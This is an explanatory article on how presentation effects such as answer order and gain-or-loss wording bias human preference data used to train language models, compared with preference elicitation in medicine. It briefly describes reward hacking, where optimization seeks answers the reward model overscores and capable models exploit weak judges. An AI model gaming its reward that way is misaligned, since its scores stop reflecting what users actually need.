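# Framing effects in human preference data used to train language models

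## What are human preference data, and what is a framing effect?

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about which answer from a language model is better, or how good an answer is. Developers use these data to train models on qualities that no program can check, such as clarity, tone and tact. The people who make the judgments are called annotators. Most work for pay through data companies, though ordinary chatbot users also supply some judgments.

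A framing effect is a systematic change in judgment caused by presenting the same content in a different way. People may favor whichever option they read first, react differently to a survival rate than to the matching death rate, or choose one option and then rate the other higher. Medicine has a long record of such effects because doctors, regulators and health economists have to ask patients what they prefer. Developers of language models also ask people for their preferences, and any effect of how they ask ends up in the training data.

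### One annotation task

Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, starts with two poems. In February 2025 he gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT the same prompt, asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in neat rhymed couplets, while the other rhymed loosely and joked about the fish's three-second memory. An annotator would see the prompt, read both poems and pick one, though no fact determines which is better.

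Other tasks give the annotator more information to base a choice on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from 21 models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One answer gave only the name Jacob Zuma. The other, which won, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a current source. The record shows which answer won but not why, so the correct name, the note of caution and the extra length all get the same credit.

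Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses many thousands of such choices to change a model's behavior. In the standard version, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions, using good answers written by people. Next they collect comparisons between pairs of model answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people choose. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Developers use this method because, as Liu and colleagues point out, politeness or creativity has no single correct answer to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

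### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add one that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then need a rule that connects those numbers to choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual one in 1952, as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

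$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores the rhymed poem 1.6 and the looser one 0.8. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the rhymed poem is 1/(1 + 0.449), or 69%. Adding five points to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

Training then compares predictions with recorded choices. The loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the annotator chose:

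$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}.$$

If the annotator picks the rhymed poem, the loss is 0.37. If she picks the other, it is 1.17. Training lowers the average loss by making small adjustments to the scores. Each vote for the rhymed poem widens the gap in proportion to 0.31 (one minus the predicted probability), and each vote against narrows it in proportion to 0.69. These adjustments balance when 69 annotators in 100 choose the rhymed poem. For a single pair, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. A real reward model shares its parameters across all pairs and cannot fit each one exactly, but training still pushes each gap toward that value.

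The way the poems are presented can change the fitted gap. Suppose the rhymed poem always appears on the left, and this position alone raises how often it is chosen from 69 to 75 times in 100. The best-fitting gap then rises from 0.80 to 1.10. The formula has no term for position, so the gap includes the effect of position as if it came from the poem itself.

In the last stage developers look for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

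$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer from $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. Developers include it because the reward model is only an estimate. Liu and colleagues describe how optimization can seek out the very answers whose scores are too high, a failure known as reward hacking, so a reward model can predict choices well on average and still be a poor target.

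Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the recorded choices themselves. This method uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the ratio of a response's probabilities under the new and old models in place of the reward model's score, so it does not correct for any effect of presentation on the choices.

### How developers collect the data in 2026

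Developers publish little about how they collect preference data. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

The companies with the best-known models disclose less. In a short paragraph of its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it hires crowd workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The paragraph doesn't include the number of workers or their instructions. On its transparency website, Anthropic adds that training data may include users' feedback and bug reports, as well as data that users have explicitly permitted it to use.

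Lambert describes how preference data is bought. A buyer and a data vendor agree on detailed written instructions, and the judgments arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth around half a million dollars, might run for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. The instructions normally stay private. A rare public example is OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, which include pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

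Response forms vary. Some interfaces offer five steps from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight steps and no tie, which forced annotators to lean one way. HelpSteer3's labels run from −3 to 3, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an NVIDIA report on a model trained partly with these data. Consumer products often have only a thumbs up and a thumbs down. Developers commonly reduce the finer scales to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert considers designing these interfaces more art than science, because nobody has studied well how small changes in them affect users.

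Projects also differ in whose preferences they ask annotators to report. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked answers by their own values and interests. The instructions stressed this because many other projects have annotators apply an outside rubric.

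Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, are also becoming a product in their own right. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference judgments as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where no program can verify the answer. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes from the workers' side a project at the data company Mercor, where several hundred people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then long lists of what makes an answer ideal.

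Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, but he reports that many newcomers skip human data and use AI judgments or a ready-made reward model instead. Cost is the obvious motive. Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarization and dialogue at a much lower price.

NVIDIA's published recipes show one way to combine human and machine judgments. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a large language model to act as a judge. It reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and returns a helpfulness score for each and a ranking score for the pair. Its training data were HelpSteer3 (about 40,000 human-labeled pairs), votes from a public chatbot arena, and synthetic safety data. The judge's scores then served as rewards in training Nemotron. Each training step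 used 128 prompts with 16 answers apiece. For each prompt, the judge compared each answer with the next, and the last with the first, for a total of 2,048 comparisons per step. After about twenty steps, it had made more comparisons than the people who labeled HelpSteer3.

Later models in the family keep this arrangement. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses a bigger judge, because more capable models had become better at exploiting the weaknesses of small ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage that combines RLHF with automatic checks, in which a reward model scores some answers and a program, such as a set of tests for code, verifies others. Both recipes rely less on human judgments, since programs check what they can and a machine judge handles the rest. But the judge in the Nano recipe got its preferences in large part from human comparisons, so any slant in those comparisons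 could affect every reward it gave.

### How medicine asks

Medical researchers use the term "elicitation" for the process of asking people for their preferences and recording them. They do this for several purposes, the most familiar of which is to make a treatment decision. For example, a man with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery and regular monitoring, and the better choice for him depends partly on how he feels about incontinence and about living with an untreated tumor.

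Regulators also consider the answers when they evaluate medical products. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an implanted weight-loss device after considering, among other evidence, a survey of what risks people with obesity would accept for a given loss of weight. The next year it published guidance that invites device makers to submit such studies. For medicines, the European Medicines Agency endorsed a framework for patient preference studies in 2022. Health economists use people's answers to measure how bad different states of health are, so that a public insurer can compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug. In methods such as the standard gamble and the time trade-off, people state what risk of death they would accept, or how many years of life they would give up, to escape a condition.

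The method closest to an annotation task is the discrete choice experiment. Researchers describe treatments by a few attributes, vary those attributes systematically, and ask people to choose between the treatments. For example, a respondent might choose between two drugs that prevent migraine (the numbers here are invented). Drug A prevents four attacks a month and causes nausea in 20% of patients, while Drug B prevents two and causes nausea in 10%. The respondent then chooses between more pairs with different numbers, for perhaps a dozen rounds in all. The designers make sure that stronger drugs do not always cause more nausea, because otherwise nobody could tell which attribute drove the choices.

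From the choices, researchers estimate an attribute weight for each feature. Say each prevented attack adds 0.6 to a drug's value and each percentage point of nausea subtracts 0.04. Then

$$V_A = 0.6 \times 4 - 0.04 \times 20 = 1.6, \qquad V_B = 0.6 \times 2 - 0.04 \times 10 = 0.8.$$

The ratio of the weights means that people would accept an extra 15 percentage points of nausea risk to prevent one more attack a month.

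To get from values to choices, researchers add a random term to each drug's value, for everything about the person and the moment that the attributes leave out, and assume that the person picks whichever total is higher. The economist Daniel McFadden worked out in the 1970s what follows if these random terms are independent and have a particular bell-like shape, the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two of them then has a logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A comes out as

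$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}.$$

This logit model is the Bradley-Terry formula with $V$ in place of $r$. The gap between the drugs is 0.8, so 69% of choices go to drug A, as with the goldfish poems.

The resemblance is closer if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. Liu and colleagues show that training such a reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between the features of two answers, which is what an analyst of migraine choices runs on differences in attacks and nausea. The migraine study has two features, named and chosen in advance, while a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 unnamed features that the network learned. An analyst who finds a suspiciously large weight on nausea can check how the survey described it, but there is no check that direct for an unnamed feature.

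### What counts as a framing effect

To test for a framing effect, researchers randomly assign people to see the same pair of options presented in one of two ways, then check whether the share choosing a given option differs between the groups by more than chance would explain. The presentations may differ in the order of the options, in whether the wording describes gains or losses, or in whether people respond with a choice, a rating or a ranking. Preference data also vary for several other reasons, which need different remedies.

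Random error occurs when people misread, get tired or have no strong view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare answers side by side and repeated some comparisons in a later session. Participants favored the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 repeats, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern fits random error that matters most in close calls. Such error pulls choices toward an even split without favoring either answer. If one vote in ten on the goldfish poems flipped at random, the rhymed poem would still lead, but its share would fall from 69% to 65% and its lead in score from 0.80 to 0.63. A framing effect pushes choices in a particular direction, and collecting more votes under the same presentation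 measures that push more precisely without removing it.

Disagreement between people can also produce the same totals. A 69% share might come from one group that mildly prefers rhyme, or from two equal groups, one of which picks the rhymed poem 90% of the time and the other 48%. In either case, no one need be confused or swayed by the layout. The basic Bradley-Terry model treats all annotators as alike, so it returns the same score gap in both cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs reflecting opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, so each can be consistent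 while answering a different question.

A preference based on a real difference in content is not a framing effect. If annotators prefer a longer answer because it includes a warning about drug interactions, they are responding to something users would also receive. Headings and bullet points are also part of the product and remain so after training, though developers worry that annotators overvalue them. An answer's position on the annotator's screen is not part of the product, so its influence on the annotator's choice is a framing effect.

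"Ninety of 100 patients survive" and "ten of 100 patients die" describe the same outcome, so a change in preference between them counts as a framing effect. But the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that logically equivalent phrases can carry different information, because speakers do not pick their words at random. A doctor who mentions survival may be hinting that the odds are good, and a patient can reasonably take the hint.

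### Equivalent questions and constructed preferences

Framing effects are usually considered errors because they violate invariance, the principle that a person's preference between A and B should not depend on how someone describes the options or which of several equivalent methods they use to ask. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) challenged the first part of this principle by showing that people's choices between the same medical programs reversed when the description changed from lives saved to lives lost. The paper explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

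The second half, procedure invariance, matters just as much for preference data. It means that choosing between two options should produce the same order as putting a value on each. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a bet with a high chance of a modest win over a bet with a small chance of a large win, but then set a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Similarly, a reward model fitted to choices and one fitted to ratings could put the same two answers in opposite orders, even if everyone involved was careful.

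Slovic argued more broadly in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that on many questions, people have no existing ranking to consult. He argued that they build a preference while they answer, using the considerations the question brings to mind, and that a different question brings different considerations to mind. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had compared this view to the umpire in an old baseball joke who insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them, while the other two umpires say they call pitches as they see them or as they are.

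If the third umpire is right about goldfish poems, it makes little sense to search for a true preference independent of the frame, but the answers may still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They object to grouping it with two other cases that look the same in the data. In one, an annotator has no view and answers only because the task requires it. In the other, answers vary with surface wording or the order of presentation, which a model should not learn. The logit formula uses only the share of choices each option receives, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

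They propose checking for consistency, since real preferences should stay the same when the session, wording or order changes. This check is sensible but incomplete. An annotator who always favors the left-hand answer will look reliable if the same answer is on the left each time, so repeating a question detects a framing effect only when the frame changes between repeats. Many judgments would pass even then. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, and attribute most of the instability to value-laden or ambiguous comparisons.

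### Where the comparison with medicine stops

Annotators' tasks differ from patients' in ways that could make framing effects larger or smaller, so findings about patients may not apply directly to annotators, even though the same formula is used for both.

A patient who chooses between treatments may have to live with the result. Even in a survey, where the choice is hypothetical, someone with migraine knows what an attack is like and has reason to care about the answer. An annotator will probably never see the conversation again. She usually judges for somebody else, following a company's instructions, and her pay depends on whether reviewers accept her work. Health economists often ask members of the public to put a value on blindness or chronic pain without having experienced either. These people may be the nearest medical counterpart to annotators, since both have to imagine another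 person's situation.

The material also differs. A discrete choice experiment reduces a treatment to a handful of attributes in a table, which a respondent can take in at a glance. A model's answer may run to several pages, with accuracy, length, tone and layout all varying at once. Order might well matter more to a reader of such answers than to the migraine patient, because the reader can get tired halfway through the second one. On the other hand, a text often contains mistakes that the reader can find and check. A plain factual error could outweigh any effect of position, whereas the migraine patient cannot tell from the table that one drug is the right answer.

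The results are also used differently. Health researchers report average weights with margins of error, and a committee considers them alongside other evidence. A reward model's scores go to an optimizer that searches for the highest-scoring answers. A committee might note a bias of a few percentage points and set it aside, but an optimizer can exploit the bias if it favors a kind of answer that the language model can reliably produce.

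## Does the order in which answers appear change which one people prefer?

Order probably shifts preferences by a few percentage points, but the best-known figures from preference data mix the effect of order with differences between the answers. Order can vary in which answer an annotator reads first, in how each answer arranges its points (perhaps benefits before risks), and in whether a pair comes early or late in a session that may include dozens of pairs. Health researchers have run experiments on all of these, mostly with short descriptions of treatments or states of health.

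### Left and right in health surveys

In a discrete choice experiment the two options usually appear side by side, and people look longer at the one on the left. Ryan, Krucien and Hermens, in *The eyes have it*, tracked the eyes of 58 current and former students as they chose one of two obesity-reduction programs, or neither, from a table listing seven attributes of each program, such as cost and time required. On average, participants looked at the left-hand program's attributes 16% longer. The last 30 participants saw the programs on opposite sides from the first 28, with the attributes in reverse order, so a difference in how interesting the programs were doesn't explain the result. *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions* reports a similar tendency to look longer at the left among people comparing two states of ill health, although three of them looked longer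 at the right.

Analysts of these surveys often need an extra constant for one side, even when neither option has a name that might attract people. This constant accounts for position, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the habit of looking left may be why it is needed, although looking longer at an option is not the same as choosing it. In *Beyond Randomization*, Mao, Kessels and Mee consider the evidence for position effects clear, and use an experiment on product packaging to show that ignoring them can severely bias the estimated attribute weights.

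The effect of order can be modest. *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions* reports 15,129 choices in which people picked the best and worst items from a short vertical list. They chose the top item as best 34% of the time and the bottom item 31% of the time. They chose the top item as worst 31% of the time and the bottom item 35% of the time.

All these people read brief entries in a table or list. The nearest medical parallel to an annotator comparing two long answers comes from research on leaflets. In *Evaluating Information Quality of Revised Patient Education Information on Colonoscopy*, the same people read and compared two sources of information about the procedure in a randomly assigned order. The team's later paper, *New Patient Education Video on Colonoscopy Preparation*, describes a clear order effect in that work, with a greater preference for the revised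 sheet among people who saw it first.

### Why the HelpSteer2 figures do not settle the matter

In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, the second response won more often, in 41.6% of tasks against 36.5% for the first. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, then rated each response from one to five on helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. After that, they chose one of six preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid. They could not call a tie, but the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments for each task and rounded the result, which produced ties in 22% of tasks.

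The dataset has about 9,100 tasks, and the gap is more than five standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often, or that the response annotators read later may have made a stronger impression.

The data cannot separate these explanations. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the quality of the two responses and $d$ for the pull of second place. For a single pair, the log odds that an annotator picks Response 2 are

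$$\log\frac{P(\text{picks 2})}{P(\text{picks 1})} = (r_2 - r_1) + d.$$

If annotators see each pair in only one order, their choices show the combined effect of quality and order, but not how much each contributes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every pair has the same quality gap. Response 2 won 53.3% of the tasks that had a winner, which corresponds to log odds of 0.13. This result would occur if second responses were better by 0.13 and order had no effect, if both responses were equally good and order favored the second by 0.13, or if second responses were worse by 0.17 and order favored them by 0.30. The true effect of order could therefore be larger than the observed preference for Response 2, or could even favor Response 1.

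Although each helpfulness rating is about one response, the ratings don't show whether annotators favored the second response for its position or its quality. Response 2 got the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, a slightly bigger gap than in the choices. Stronger models in second place would produce such a gap, but an order effect could too. The same annotators gave the ratings and the choices, with both responses in front of them. If the later response impressed them more because of its position, they could have rated it higher and then chosen it to match. The choices did track the ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness. Ratings from people who had seen only one response of each pair would be a better check.

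### What a swap would show

A developer can separate the two terms by randomizing which answer goes first in each pair. Strong models' answers then appear second about half the time, and any preference for one position that remains over many pairs is an order effect. Showing the same pair in both orders, ideally to different annotators, is more informative. In the earlier goldfish example, annotators would choose the rhymed poem 69 times in 100 on its merits, but they chose it 75 times in 100 when it was on the left. If the poems trade places, position works against the rhymed poem and its share falls to 62. The log odds of choosing it are 1.10 in one order and 0.50 in the other. Half their sum, 0.80, is the gap between the poems, and half their difference, 0.30, is the effect of position.

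Testing for an order effect need not be expensive. About 1,800 independent judgments give an 80% chance of detecting a 53.3% preference for one position, at the usual 5% significance threshold. NVIDIA's vendor was already collecting three to five judgments on each of thousands of tasks, so it could have shown some annotators each pair in reverse order without adding any work.

The successor dataset is larger but leaves the same question open. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) infer "low position bias" because the mean preference in each part of the data is small relative to its standard deviation. Preferences in the table below are on a scale from −3 to 3, and a positive mean favors Response 2. The last column shows each mean divided by its standard error, treating tasks as independent.

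| Data | Tasks | Mean preference | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | +0.065 | 3.6 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.3 |
| General | 18,638 | +0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | +0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | +0.042 | 2.2 |

The overall mean is close to zero partly because opposite preferences in different parts of the data cancel out. On code, annotators favored Response 1 about twice as strongly as the earlier dataset's annotators favored Response 2. The standard deviation is a poor measure for judging the size of these preferences because it mostly reflects how much the pairs differ from one another. A preference can be small relative to the standard deviation and still be far too large to be due to chance.

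The reversal on code suggests that annotators don't simply favor whatever they read last, since they would then favor Response 2 on code as well. The researchers drew responses from 17 models, including some that specialize in code, and placing these models unevenly between the two positions could easily produce a lean in either direction. Software engineers may also compare programs differently from how other annotators compare essays. Wang, Zeng and colleagues again name both uneven sampling and annotator bias as possible causes. Their figures put a rough limit on the practical damage, because even the lean on code amounts to one step on the scale in about every eight tasks.

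### An early test with swapped answers

In a side study, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had human judges compare pairs of answers, then swapped the order. Their paper, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, is mainly about AI judges. They recruited 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into 25 groups of three. Each group received one question and 15 pairs of model answers to it. Every worker saw each pair in both orders, making 30 comparisons.

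The researchers counted a judgment as biased if the worker picked the first answer both times or the last answer both times. The human rate was 20%, counting only the more common of these two patterns. Someone clicking at random would produce each pattern in 25% of pairs.

A reversal rate below 25% cannot show that order had no effect. Careless clicking also produces reversals, but equally in both directions, so an order effect would appear as a difference between the directions. If workers stuck with the first position in 20% of pairs and with the last position in another 20%, the two would cancel, and the first answer would win half of all comparisons. If they never stuck with the last position, the first answer would win 60%. The published figure is compatible with anything in between, or with the same range in favor of the last answer. A 60% win rate would be three times as far from an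 even split as the rate in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Parts of the setup probably made order matter less than it would in ordinary annotation. The workers could check both candidates against a reference answer. They also saw each pair in both orders within the same batch of 30, so anyone who remembered their first choice could repeat it. But workers were instructed to open System A's answer before System B's, which may have made order matter more. Many annotation screens show both answers at once and let people start with either. A stronger test would use long, open-ended answers, give each order to different people, and publish the rates for both directions.

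### Risks first or benefits first

The order of points within an option can matter too. The drug tamoxifen lowers the chance of a first breast cancer in women at high risk, but it has serious side effects, and many women find it hard to decide whether to take it. Clinics offer decision aids that lay out the options and the odds. Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, tested whether such an aid might itself push women toward one choice.

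The researchers gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer one of several versions of a decision aid about tamoxifen. The trial had a factorial design, which means that it varied several features at once, in different combinations. This let the researchers test each feature with the whole sample and see whether one feature changed the effect of another. Two of the features were whether the drug's risks or benefits came first and whether the aid included information about competing health risks.

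Women who read about the risks first thought more favorably of tamoxifen than women who read about the benefits first. The passage they read last seems to have influenced them more. But the difference disappeared among women who also read about competing health risks. Perhaps this information gave them a fixed standard for judging the figures on tamoxifen, so the last passage had less influence. The trial did not test that explanation directly, but it does show that an order effect can depend on what other information people have.

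Health economists have looked for the same kind of effect in choice experiments and often not found it. Mulhern et al. (2016), in *Is Dimension Order Important when Valuing Health States Using Discrete Choice Experiments*, studied this using the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire that describes health in five dimensions, such as mobility and pain. Respondents chose between two health profiles and immediate death, and different groups saw the dimensions in different orders. According to the conference abstract, *Valuing EQ-5D-5L using discrete choice experiments with duration* (2016), the order had no major impact on the values and no group seemed to find the task harder. *Order of Presentation of Dimensions Does Not Systematically Bias Utility Weights* reports a second null result in its title, for a ten-dimension measure of quality of life with cancer.

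These results have shaped practice. In *Danish value sets for the EORTC QLU-C10D utility instrument*, which covers the same cancer measure, the researchers showed everyone the dimensions in the same order but randomized which scenario appeared as Situation A and which as Situation B.

A larger trial, reported in *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment* (Wang, Rowen and colleagues, 2025), had less clear results. The researchers randomly assigned 2,463 members of the public in the United Kingdom and Australia to see health attributes such as mobility either above or below wellbeing attributes such as loneliness. Each person made 13 choices between lives described by 13 attributes and a duration. The researchers call the evidence for an order effect mixed, though they conclude that attribute order can influence preferences. They also cite earlier studies in which an attribute's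 prominence seemed to depend on its position in the task.

Order clearly affects where people look, so it is a little surprising that these effects are not more consistent. In the eye-tracking experiment by Ryan and colleagues, participants looked at the top two attributes 30% longer than at those in the middle, and at the bottom two 16% less. The inconsistency may be because tables make it easy to find what matters. The rows stay in the same place from one choice to the next, and both Wang, Rowen and colleagues and the Danish team highlighted the rows that differed. Someone who cares about pain can go straight to that row wherever it is. The women in the tamoxifen trial had to read through an explanation, much as an annotator has to read through two long answers. The null results from tables are therefore only weak evidence that order doesn't affect preferences between model answers.

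The order of points inside an answer also differs from the order of answers on the screen because the language model determines only the first. It can, for example, put the benefits of a drug last. If annotators reward that arrangement, training can teach the model to use it, and users will then see it in answers, as they do headings and bullet points. However, Ubel and colleagues measured what women thought of tamoxifen, whereas annotators judge which text is better, so an answer that makes the drug sound more attractive might not win more comparisons.

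### Earlier and later pairs in a session

People also change how they answer as a session goes on. Ryan and colleagues found that participants spent less time looking at each piece of information in later choices. This time fell fastest near the start, even though participants had already done two practice rounds. They may have become more efficient, more tired or both.

Earlier questions can also change what people think about when they answer later ones. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how the public values health gains for children, discusses this problem for the person trade-off, a method in which people say how many patients would have to gain one benefit to match a given number gaining another. It cites work by Ubel that found strong order effects. People anchored on the group sizes in one question when answering the next, and questions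 that made them think about fairness affected their later answers. The plan also raises the concern that a question about children with short lives could lead people to focus on length of life, even when the next question is about its quality.

Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that people who labeled tweets as hateful or offensive judged them differently depending on the order in which they saw them. Those annotators judged one tweet at a time. Comparing two answers may partly protect against this, because an annotator who has become stricter over the day is stricter with both. Tiredness is harder to cancel out, since a tired annotator may read the first answer properly and skim the second. The effect of position would then grow over the session, and an average for the whole dataset would understate it for pairs judged late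 in a session.

To correct for a sequence effect, a developer needs to know whether fatigue or the earlier items caused it. *Administration-order effects in head-to-head comparisons of the EQ-5D-3L and EQ-5D-5L descriptive systems* uses a design that can separate these causes. In a British household survey, one group answered an older health questionnaire halfway through the interview and a newer one about three-quarters of the way through. Another group answered the newer one at the same late point but never saw the older one. Both groups had already spent a long time being interviewed, so a difference between their answers to the newer questionnaire would suggest that the older one had influenced them. A data vendor could run a similar test by placing the same pair of answers late in every session and varying what comes before it.

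Ryan and colleagues recommend showing each person the choices in a different random order, so that no item is always first or last. This evens out the effect of order across items, but an annotator's judgment of a pair may still depend on the pairs she has just read.

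## Does wording a question in terms of gains or losses change the judgment?

Gain or loss wording often changes people's judgments in health surveys, although clearer numbers can shrink or remove the effect. There is much less evidence about annotators. They may see such wording in the question they are asked, such as "which answer is better?" or "which is more harmful?", and in the responses they judge, which may describe the same risk as a chance of survival or a chance of death.

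### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman used prospect theory to explain how people choose between two programs for fighting an outbreak that threatens to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984, *Choices, Values, and Frames*). Another group saw the same programs described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option. Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues (2022), in *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, explain that the word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at zero deaths, so every death is a loss.

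Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, write the value of a gamble that yields $x$ with probability $p$ and $y$ with probability $q$ as

$$V = \pi(p)\,v(x) + \pi(q)\,v(y).$$

Here $\pi$ converts probabilities into the weights people give them, and $v$ converts gains and losses into value. The curve $v$ flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave it a specific form, with numbers they estimated from choices between money gambles:

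$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The outbreak problem illustrates this, assuming the same numbers apply to lives and people take the probabilities at face value. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 106, while the gamble is worth a third of 278, or 93, so the certain option has the higher value. In the other version, 400 certain deaths are worth −439, while the gamble is worth two-thirds of −627, or −418, so the gamble has the higher value.

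The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Kahneman and Tversky report that most students in one sample refused to risk $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30. Under the formula, the break-even point is about $25. The reversal in the outbreak problem comes from the bend in the curve. Loss aversion does not cause it, because the 2.25 multiplies both options in the version about deaths.

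Some psychologists doubt that people do anything like this calculation. Giuliani and colleagues describe work in which the pleasantness of the words describing each option was enough to predict the choice, without a reference point. Both explanations predict that wording matters, but the second would apply more easily to model answers, which are text and rarely contain gambles.

### Risky choices, single attributes and rejections

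The outbreak problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Attribute framing changes the description of a single feature, for example by calling beef 80% lean instead of 20% fat. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, considers attribute framing effects robust, although he knows of no meta-analysis that measures their overall size. He also cites evidence that they weaken or vanish once people have tried the product. Attribute framing might therefore affect annotators less, because they can read the answer itself instead of relying on a description.

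Researchers can also leave the options unchanged and ask people to reject one instead of choosing one. With two options, rejecting B means keeping A, so the two questions should produce the same preferences. This version is closest to an annotation task, since a developer can ask for the better or worse answer without changing either text.

### Survival and death rates for lung cancer

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some saw how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others saw how many would be dead.

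| Time | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 247 respondents who read the survival figures preferred radiation to surgery, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the death figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students with statistical training than among patients. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, cite a smaller shift from the same research, in which the share choosing surgery fell from 75% to 58%. McNeil and colleagues also varied whether they named the treatments and whether they gave life expectancies, so the two sets of figures may come from different versions of the survey.

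Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. Their 1992 formula gives the same result. Radiation's early advantage is worth about 70% as much as surgery's advantage at five years when the figures are survival rates, and about 120% as much when they are death rates.

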